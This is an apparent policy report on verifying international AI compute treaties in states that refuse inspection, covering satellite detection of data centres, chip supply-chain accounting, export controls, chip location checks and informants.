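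These features vary between countries and companies. American substations usually stand in the open, while Chinese ones are often inside a plain building with cables coming out of it. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* describes a site in Indiana built this way, with an estimated 1,037 megawatts of IT power (power for the computers alone). The site is the second-largest AI data centre Epoch AI knows of. Epoch AI estimated its capacity from regulatory filings and outside reporting as well as images, but a Verifier looking at a similar site in a closed country would have no filings. Epoch AI expects Amazon's design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

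Analysts need images in which each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less to identify most of this equipment, and about 30 centimetres to count the fans on a cooling unit. Commercial images cost from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with ten-metre pixels, which are too coarse to show equipment but do show cleared land and new buildings.

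Construction is the easiest stage to follow. Builders clear the ground, lay foundations, put up a steel frame and a roof, and then install the cooling and electrical equipment. Images of the foundations may show where the rows of computer racks will go, which the roof later hides. Archived images are therefore useful to a Verifier that becomes suspicious of a building years later.

The Federation of American Scientists used such images to check statements by the developer Khazna about a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". A Verifier could use the same method to check a government's declaration about a building site.

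Ordinary photographs are less useful once a site is finished, because little changes outside. Thermal images can help show whether it is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a working data centre may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day, since its chips run constantly. The resolution of commercial thermal images is improving. The HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, can distinguish features about 3.5 metres across, which is probably enough to tell a hot roof from the chillers beside it.

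### Epoch AI's survey

Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from a company announcement, a news story or a database, and then looks for it in satellite images. For example, after the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts searched images of the county. They noticed a large area of freshly cleared land and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

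They then look for documents. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the application gives the number and capacity of the generators. It may also include blueprints and the owner's name. Companies themselves sometimes publish the power capacity or the number of chips.

If nobody has published the power capacity, Epoch AI estimates it from the cooling equipment:

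IT power = (capacity of one cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

The analysts estimate the capacity of a cooling unit from its type, size and fans, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They include an overhead for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow given in a permit implied almost exactly the same figure.

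Epoch AI reckons that 80 per cent of its estimates of a data centre's IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Suppose a treaty limited sites to 100 megawatts of IT power and a verifier estimated that one used 130. The true figure could easily be 93, so a committee should hesitate to call this a violation. Even at an estimate of 140, there would be about a one-in-ten chance that the site was legal, if errors in both directions are equally common. Epoch AI also adjusted its model to fit some of the sites used to test it, so the errors could be larger in a country whose equipment it has never checked against documents.

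Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much bigger error. Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts of power, which was implausible for a building of that size. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six separate sources for the power of each building. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and it settled on 147.

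The method also works in China, though fewer documents are available. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a campus in Inner Mongolia where builders began clearing land in October 2023. Epoch AI judged the first building to be operating by June 2025, because the building was complete and its turning fans had left coloured smears in the image. In March 2026, water vapour was visible above some of that building's cooling towers, while a crane still stood over another building. By May, the second building also had turning fans, and cars were parked in front. A third was running by August, raising the estimated total from 41,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents in about three months. An analyst who checked the campus twice a year could have missed this increase for months.

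Epoch AI's latest survey totals cover 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. It estimates that on 3 December 2026 the survey included 46 per cent of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent. In September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the survey covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent of capacity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a share of 15 per cent of chips from an earlier version of the survey.

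The 46 per cent figure is not the chance of finding a hidden site. It understates what the method can find, because Epoch AI concentrates on big sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so some of the missing capacity is at sites it could find but has not studied. But most of the surveyed sites are in the United States, where permits are public and companies like to advertise. The share would presumably be lower in a country that published nothing. Epoch AI also warns that many sites below 100 megawatts may be missing, and that together they could hold a significant amount of computing power.

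### Why detection weakens below 10 megawatts

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the size below which a data centre looks like any other building depends mainly on how it is cooled. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers are economic only above about 5 to 10 megawatts, so smaller sites use the same cooling equipment as ordinary businesses.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite could see | Buildings with similar equipment |
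|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a hall of some 2,000 square metres | Few; cooling towers are unusual on buildings this small |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or the ground | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with small air-conditioning units | 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have units of this kind |

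Data centres at the largest of these sizes are recognisable because they are small buildings with heavy cooling. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. A 2,000-square-metre building with an array of cooling towers is therefore very unusual.

Koopmanschap and Barten support this with an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to sort satellite pictures into data centres and other buildings. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

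Four sites are too few to establish a size limit for detection. A classifier that recognised half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about one time in 16. The sample also had no missed site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the cut-off could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure comes from this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The argument about cooling equipment is stronger evidence that detection gets harder somewhere in this range.

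Finding a data centre in a country is also harder than recognising one in a picture. If a program wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary buildings, a search of 100,000 large buildings would produce about 1,000 false leads, and somebody would have to check each one. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find even hyperscale sites, those of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, without some idea of where to look. Epoch AI's discoveries usually begin with a tip, which supports this view. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10 megawatts are mostly detectable, but they count sales records, informants and building permits among the methods of detection.

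Money is a smaller obstacle for a government. At $15 per square kilometre, photographing all of China once would cost about $144 million, roughly a twentieth of the cost that Epoch AI's figures imply for building a single 100-megawatt data centre. Pictures sharp enough to show fans would cost more, but a Verifier could use free images to find new construction and buy sharp ones only for those sites.

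All these estimates assume that nobody has tried to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret data centres of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They say that they have not studied deliberate hiding in enough depth and that their estimates for it are very uncertain. A committee that searched a country and found nothing could therefore be fairly confident that no large site was operating openly, but less confident that none existed at all.

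### Methods that need permission

Satellites can photograph a site without the state's consent, and the committee could buy commercial images without relying on a member's spy agency. The IAEA already has its own team of image analysts. The committee could also publish commercial images more easily than classified ones, so a government accused of a violation could examine the evidence.

Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side, but they need access to the country's airspace. In spring 2025, for example, a commissioned flight photographed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The company had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, and the Federation of American Scientists calls this a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines. A satellite image from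 October showed 12, and by then the company was allowed to keep 15. A government that refused monitoring would be unlikely to allow such a flight, but satellites could also have counted the turbines, which stood outdoors in rows.

In electricity records, a data centre stands out mainly because it draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Getting these records usually requires the power company's cooperation. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating from a site's energy use how many computing operations it has performed, but they expect this to reveal only large violations.

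Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines draw power as steadily as data centres do. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. A data centre of 0.1 megawatts would be one of millions of customers of similar size in the United States alone. Power records are most useful together with images, because a building that looks ordinary may use an unusual amount of electricity.

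A verifier without access to a state's records can still look for power lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that public satellite images show the lines that supply aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need amounts of power comparable to large data centres. It also describes electricity data as less sensitive than most intelligence, so governments might share it more readily with an international body.

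Ground sensors can detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions from computing and cooling equipment, but only near the building. They can therefore help confirm a suspicion about one site but are of little use for searching a whole country.

Using permits and company records to find data centres requires no formal consent, but a state that refuses monitoring can stop publishing them. It has less control over foreign suppliers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centres contain many specialised parts besides chips, so a supplier's public statements or private records could reveal a site. A state that buys cooling equipment or generators abroad would leave such records in other countries.

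### How much a 10-megawatt site can train

The size at which detection weakens matters because a fairly small site can train a powerful model given enough time. The 10,000 H100s in the earlier example perform about 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so they would need about a month for a run of 10^25 operations and about ten months for 10^26. The table extends the calculation to other sizes, again at 40 per cent utilisation.

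| H100-equivalents | 10^24 operations | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (about 100 MW) | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
| 10,000 (about 10 MW) | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 (about 1 MW) | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 100 (about 0.1 MW) | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |

These figures assume calculations with 16-bit numbers. According to Epoch AI, most frontier developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. If utilisation stayed the same, all the times would halve, and a 10-megawatt site could complete 10^26 operations in about five months. However, the table covers only one successful run. A secret programme would also need computing power for experiments and failed attempts, so it would take longer or need a bigger site.

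In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that many of them used far fewer. Anthropic is one of the leading developers, so training a model near the frontier no longer necessarily requires a giant site.

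This creates a serious problem for compute limits that rely on satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed treaties that set absolute limits on training, two of which set the limit at 10^27 operations. To exceed that in ten months, a state would need about 100 megawatts, and a Verifier would have a good chance of noticing such a site. But that limit would have allowed most of the Claude models of 2026, as would a limit of 10^26.

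A treaty meant to prevent models of that kind would need a lower limit on training compute, which smaller sites could break. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes 10^24 FLOP, which a container of 100 H100-equivalents could reach in ten months. Besides using satellites, it would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100s, which means access to the chips or to purchase records. If states refuse such monitoring, outside searches could support a limit on very large training runs, but not one this strict.

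Large sites give early warning. At Horinger, about 20 months passed between the first clearing of land and the first working building, and a Verifier could have used all that time to prepare a response. The warning is shorter when a developer installs chips in an existing building, as xAI did in Memphis.

### Chips, users and purposes

A Verifier that has found a large data centre still has to work out what is in it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers satellite images unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Epoch AI is more optimistic, because AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. It counts two of the three zones at the Horinger campus as AI facilities for this reason. But the equipment shows only how much heat the building can remove, so the identification is more reliable when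 a company has also announced what it is building.

Even if the chips are certainly for AI, their number and type matter a lot. Epoch AI infers both from company statements and from estimates of which chips each company owns. The results for three Chinese sites and the one in Indiana vary widely.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW | Chips, by Epoch AI's estimate |
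|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 | 32,000 | 190 | Nvidia H20 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 480 | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 | 123,000 | 560 | Huawei Ascend 910C |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 | Amazon Trainium2 |

Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a site with almost the same power as Horinger but only about two-fifths of the computing capacity. An analyst who guessed the wrong chips for Zhangbei could overestimate its capacity by a factor of two and a half, and sharper images of the roof would not correct the error.

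A data centre's user may also be unknown. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* identifies ByteDance only as a possible owner and user of the chips there. Companies often rent computing power from one another under secret contracts, and one site may serve several customers. If a treaty limited what a particular company or ministry could train, a Verifier might know the location of every data centre in the country and still not know which ones that organisation was using.

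Images also don't reveal what the chips are computing. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips at Horinger could train a model with 10^26 8-bit operations in about 18 days, or they could spend that time answering questions from the public. TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia that may eventually draw about a gigawatt. According to people familiar with the matter, DeepSeek intends to use the chips to run its models for customers and has no current plans to train there. Satellites could follow the construction from the start, but the buildings, chillers and substation would look the same if DeepSeek later decided to train a model at the site.

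## Counting chips and hearing from insiders

An AI chip usually passes through several countries before it reaches a closed data centre, and companies along the way keep records of it. The engineers who use the chip know what it is computing. A Verifier can reach both sources without permission from the Prover's government, but it needs a supplier state to help it get the records and an engineer to tell it about the computing, which may put the engineer at serious risk.

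### From the lithography machine to the buyer

The most advanced chips begin with a lithography machine that uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuits on silicon wafers. The processor that leaves the factory must then be joined to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that supply data fast enough for AI work. Koopmanschap and Barten name very few firms at most of these steps, as does *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

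| Step | Main firms | What their records could show |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | How many machines exist and which factories have them |
| Advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan), with about 90 per cent of the market | How many processors each customer ordered |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | How many finished AI chips the memory could supply |
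| Packaging, which joins processor and memory | Mostly TSMC | How many finished chips left the plant |
| Design and sale | Mostly Nvidia; also AMD, Intel, Huawei and others | The first buyer |
| Servers | Dell, HPE, Supermicro, Lenovo | The customer who received the machines |

The draft agreement proposes collecting several years of sales records from chip designers and server makers and having foreign inspectors check samples. According to the draft, even classified government programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

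Supply-chain tracking is much better than satellites at finding small data centres, which look like any other building but use chips from the same few factories as everyone else's. The draft agreement therefore rates it as very useful for finding clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents, but gives satellites that rating only for clusters of 10,000 or more.

Apart from Huawei and Lenovo, the firms in the table are based in the United States or in places that cooperate closely with it, so the US government can demand many of these records or ask friendly governments for them. The Chinese government would have a much harder time using the same method to check the United States.

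### What the balance leaves over

To estimate how many chips a state could be hiding, a Verifier can draw up a balance:

possible hidden chips = made + imported + smuggled in − exported − scrapped − accounted for

UN inspectors did a similar calculation for Iraq's chemical bombs. For the world as a whole, imports and exports cancel out, so the Verifier can subtract the chips with known owners from the chips produced. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with figures from Epoch AI.

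| | Millions of chips |
|---|---|
| Produced worldwide | 20.2 |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 |
| Remainder | 4.5 |
| Part of the remainder attributed to China | 1.12 |
| Part of the remainder with other owners | 3.36 |

The other owners are smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining chips, which would leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat this number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

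That last step is a judgement. If further work traced three-quarters of the remaining 4.5 million chips, about 1.1 million would be left, but if it traced only half, 2.25 million would be. The total could also be higher than 4.5 million, because companies may have resold chips they bought, rented them out or lost them to thieves. It is also unclear how much computing power these figures represent, because Koopmanschap and Barten write of "frontier AI chips", and a million of the newest chips can do several times as much work as a million H100s.

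A million H100-equivalents in one place would draw about 1,000 megawatts and could perform 10^27 operations in a month. Satellites would probably find a site that large anyway, but they might miss much smaller ones, which the balance is far too rough to exclude. The world's chip accounts would have to be accurate to about 0.05 per cent to rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, which could perform 10^26 operations in ten months.

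Counting chips works better for a country that has few of them. Suppose exporters' records show that 3,000 H100s have ever entered a country that cannot make its own chips. Even if the true number were three times as high, a training run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten months.

Some chips would go unmonitored even if states accepted inspections. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff wrote the draft agreement, guesses that they would amount to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, but stresses that nobody knows. The number should fall as these chips wear out, provided no new unmonitored ones are added.

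### Conditions that suppliers attach to sales

A supplier state can require information as a condition of sale. In January 2026, the United States stopped presuming it would refuse exports to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 and began reviewing them case by case. According to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), exporters must certify that the customer has sufficient security procedures and identify remote users in certain countries. A third party must also test the product in the United States before export.

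The licences are useful records. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the export of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, according to congressional records described in Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). That is nearly four-fifths of the 1.12 million chips attributed to China in the balance. But some approved chips may not have been delivered, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, so a Verifier would need the delivery records to know how many chips to add.

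Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, remote access to more than a set amount of computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, so the limit equals about 750 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations.

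The exporter must find out whom the data centre serves. If the operator cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter is presumed under the rule to have known of the forbidden use. Refusing to answer therefore carries a commercial penalty, whatever the reason. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a connected cluster over several sites.

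The same rule requires licences for chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore and several other countries that Washington considers likely transit points. Malaysia's trade minister said that the country would itself require data centres to disclose their imports of graphics processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Because chips can be smuggled after they are sold, tracking them requires more than the first buyer's name. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that American prosecutors have accused three people of conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, and that a November 2025 indictment in another case described a route through Thailand and Malaysia. Representative Michael McCaul alleges that Nvidia chips sold to Megaspeed,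 a Singapore company, also ended up in China. If he is right, sales records alone would have wrongly placed those chips in Singapore.

### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, is meant to catch such diversions. The version that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would give companies six months from enactment to equip export-controlled chips with a "location verification mechanism", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*. Exporters would also have to report diversion or tampering.

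The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Two related bills would go with it. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) explains that the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over chip exports, and that the Match Act would require American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

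One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies after t milliseconds can be at most 100t kilometres away. A chip moved from Singapore to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 45 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore.

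Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that smugglers could route location signals through other computers or switch them off, and that the tracking system would itself be a target for hackers. Rerouting is a serious problem for checks that rely on internet addresses, but less so for checks that time the signal, because a detour only makes the chip seem further away. But a state laboratory might extract the secret key from a chip in Beijing and install it in a device in Singapore, which would then answer in the chip's place.

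Hoefer also points out that knowing where a chip is helps little without knowing who is using it. A processor in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A timing check would give the same result in both cases, so it would have to accompany the customer checks in the November rule.

Location checks are better at detecting smuggling than at monitoring a state that imports chips legally. Such a state's chips are in the right country, and those at a military site will probably never connect to a foreign server. The Verifier would notice only that they had stopped replying, which also happens when chips break. The supplier could withhold repairs or further sales until the owner explained, but this would pressure the owner without revealing what the chips were doing.

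Supplier states also need to cooperate with one another. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration promising joint action against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, as VOA (2026) reports. South Korea and Singapore signed, but the Netherlands, home to ASML, and Taiwan, home to most of TSMC's factories, did not.

### A state that makes its own chips

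China is the hardest case, because it both makes AI chips and obtains foreign ones illegally. The draft agreement gives an unsourced estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have already been smuggled into China. The lower end is believable, because 100,000 H100s would be worth roughly $3 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, and prosecutors allege that a single conspiracy involved billions of dollars. The upper end would mean about $31 billion of illegal trade.

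A Verifier cannot simply add these chips to the 1.12 million attributed to China, because some may already be in that figure and others may still be recorded as belonging to a company elsewhere.

Chinese output is also hard to estimate. The two sites with Huawei chips in Epoch AI's survey, Horinger and Bayin Ulanqab, have a combined capacity of about 204,000 H100-equivalents. If Epoch AI has identified the chips correctly, this is a rough minimum for the Huawei chips installed in China. It doesn't measure annual production, and foreign firms may have made some of the parts.

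A Verifier could try to estimate chip production from a factory's capacity, but would also need to know the yield, the share of chips that work, which is a closely guarded commercial secret. Suppose a plant processes 10,000 wafers a month for AI chips, and each wafer has room for 60 of them. If 20 per cent of the chips work, the plant produces 1.44 million working chips a year. If 60 per cent work, it produces 4.32 million, so a Verifier who knew everything except the yield would be unsure of the total by a factor of three.

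Counting the scarcest part may give a better estimate. If every chip needs eight stacks of memory and the country can obtain only a million stacks, it can finish at most 125,000 chips, however many processors it makes. The Verifier could then monitor foreign memory makers and memory smuggling instead of estimating yields. This stops working once the country makes enough memory itself.

Foreign equipment makers' sales records are another source of information about Chinese chip production. Eastland reports that ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The company does not sell EUV machines there, but it does sell older models, and its records show who bought them. If the Match Act ended these sales, Chinese production would probably grow more slowly, but outsiders would also learn less about it.

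Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a factory for frontier AI chips in secret, because such plants are too large and complex. They expect this to change if simpler chips become sufficient for dangerous models. Even when outsiders can see a factory, they cannot count the chips that leave it, which is much the same difficulty as with a known data centre.

### States that stay outside the draft agreement

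The draft agreement, written for a coalition led by the United States and China, is unusually explicit about states that refuse to join. By default, members would not sell these states AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and they would have to authorise and track sales of other advanced chips. Non-members could still rent computing power in member states, where inspectors would monitor its use, but the coalition could end that access. Permission to own AI chips is meant to encourage states to join.

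The agreement would encourage but not require members to gather intelligence on outsiders. If a member had "credible evidence" that any state was working towards superintelligence, it could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hackers, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. These are a last resort. Except in emergencies, the member should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop.

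A state outside the agreement has not promised to follow its limits, so the coalition would judge only whether that state is dangerous. The draft makes it easier to conclude that it is, because it assumes that unauthorised AI development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, and the accuser would not have to prove intent. A cluster of about 100 H100 chips could exceed the training limit. Satellites are very unlikely to detect a cluster that small, so the evidence to justify a strike might have to come from sales records or informants.

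This is a weak basis for using force. The draft does not define credible evidence, and the attacking state would make the first judgement. An Executive Council would review the action, but it decides by consensus and its initial members are the United States and China, so either could block a finding against itself. Governments would rely on the kind of incomplete accounts and human sources that misled them about Iraq.

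The arrangements would also affect some outsiders much more than others. A small country that imports all its chips would soon fall behind, but a nuclear power with its own chip factories could manage without imports, and bombing its data centres might start a war. The draft depends on both the United States and China joining, and if either stayed out, it offers no comparable way to restrain that country.

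A state that wanted to leave would also have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under supervision. The draft acknowledges that North Korea left the NPT and accepted the sanctions that followed, so a determined government might ignore these duties too.

Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States. The draft suggests a similar arrangement for AI, which would bring most of the world's advanced chip production under monitoring without requiring Taiwan to sign.

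### What people could reveal

Chip records can show that a state has more computing power than it declared, but not what that computing power is for. An engineer on the project could explain that. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three ways of learning from people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. It suggests that each could verify compliance on its own if fully implemented, but rates the effectiveness of all three as unclear.

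The case for them is that large AI projects need many people. The published lists of contributors name 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and probably leave out the builders, technicians and suppliers. If each of n people has an independent probability p of revealing the project in a given year, the probability that at least one does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

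| Yearly chance per person | 30 people | 300 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1 per cent | 3% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.01 per cent | 0.3% | 3% | 10% |

Nobody knows the value of p, but the Soviet germ-weapons programme suggests it can be tiny. If 20,000 people worked in it for 15 years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected, the programme had one defection of that importance in 300,000 person-years. At the same rate, a secret AI project with 300 staff would average one such defection every thousand years.

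AI researchers are probably more likely to talk than Soviet biologists were. Many have worked abroad or have friends in foreign companies, and some are frightened of what they are building. But a government could choose people without foreign ties, keep the team small and watch it closely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also expects AI systems to take over some of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could talk. It raises the possibility of training those systems to report violations. The government could remove this training, though the people who did so would then know about it.

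The strongest versions of these methods require the Prover's consent. In a full whistleblower programme, employees could confidentially check what their employer had told the Verifier, and would meet the Verifier's staff regularly so that nobody could easily silence them. A closed state would allow neither, but other governments could still offer whistleblowers an anonymous channel, money and a safe place to live.

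The draft agreement would require its members to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe travel, though an engineer in a closed state would still have to get out of the country first. Two American laws are precedents. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 people a year, counting their immediate families, outside the normal immigration rules, and a 1992 law provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union.

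Interviews can take place abroad, with emigrants, former employees or foreign technicians who installed the cooling systems. These people may know where a site is and how large it is, but they seldom know what its chips computed. Interviewers can check separate accounts of the same site for contradictions. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* does not recommend developing them because they could be abused.

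A Verifier can also watch where researchers work. The MIRI researcher guesses that frontier algorithms would improve at perhaps a third of their present rate without the 500 most important people working on them. If several of these people left their jobs and stopped publishing at the same time, a foreign government would have reason to ask why. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly inferred that the work had become secret.

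National intelligence depends least on the Prover's cooperation. It includes spies, intercepted communications and hacking, and a successful operation could obtain the training records. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a country with a weak intelligence service might rely on the United States to catch China cheating, and on China to catch the United States, since each has a strong interest in catching the other. But a rival also has an interest in exaggerating, as the American accusation about "yellow rain" showed. A committee would therefore have to decide how much of the evidence behind an accusation it needed to see.

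### Danger, fabrication and espionage

Informants can face severe punishment for what they reveal. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's secret nuclear site, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. Israel had not joined the NPT, so what he revealed did not breach that treaty.

Informants are most at risk in small projects, where few people could have been the source. A committee would want precise details to check the story, but a date or a room number known to only five people might identify the informant. Promises of protection help little if the informant or their family is still in the country.

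Some informants also make things up. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States presented his account to the Security Council in February 2003. He later admitted inventing it. He had been seeking asylum in Germany, which gave him a reason to offer information that seemed valuable.

Rewards therefore help the Verifier hear about more real violations, but they also make each report weaker evidence. Suppose that without rewards, a convincing report would emerge in 50 per cent of cases if a state was violating and in 5 per cent if it was complying. A report would then be ten times as likely under a violation, which is a likelihood ratio of 10. If rewards raised the two chances to 70 and 20 per cent, the ratio would fall to 3.5.

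The best protection against false reports is to ask informants for details that another source can check. Satellite images or sales records may confirm an address, a supplier's name or the serial numbers of some chips. Curveball claimed that the laboratories he described were on lorries, which made them hard to look for. A second informant helps only if he did not hear the story from the first, or from the same exile group.

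The Prover will regard much of this as espionage, and often it will be right. A foreign agency that breaks into a laboratory's network to look for a forbidden training run could also copy the model. The draft agreement nonetheless counts cyber operations and signals collection as national technical means, and forbids members to interfere with them as long as they are consistent with international law. Governments that signed such a clause would probably still hunt for spies. If a closed state then imprisons an engineer for contacting a foreign embassy, it may be hiding a violation or only enforcing the kind of secrecy law most countries have.

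## Proving how chips were used without admitting inspectors

A Verifier may be fairly sure from satellites, sales records and informants that a building holds 100,000 AI chips, but unable to tell what they compute. A government that bars foreign visitors might still let a sealed meter record the current in its power cables, for instance, or hand over mathematical evidence that a training run went as declared. Such methods could provide evidence about software that satellites cannot. But they all require the Prover's consent, and most require that someone the Verifier trusts handle the equipment at least once.

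### Four claims and six layers

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^26 operations, and a state declares its data centres and what each one did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* breaks the question of compliance down into four claims:

- The state described its declared work accurately.
- The declared work kept to the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
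- The state has no undeclared data centres big enough to matter.

If all four claims are true, the state is complying. A violator needs to lie about only one, and will choose the one that the Verifier checks worst. If the Verifier would catch a lie about hidden sites only 20 per cent of the time, but a lie about any of the other three claims 90 per cent of the time, its chance of catching a clever violator is about 20 per cent.

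The same working paper groups verification methods into six layers. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The other three use security features built into AI chips, taps that read data passing through network cables, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. Any one layer, if fully implemented, could check all four claims, at least for work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Smaller projects could go undetected within the margins of error.

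The technical layers also need detailed declarations, which would include the model, its training data and its code. No government would simply send these to a rival, so much of the engineering is for checking files that the Verifier is never allowed to read.

### Committing to a record of the run

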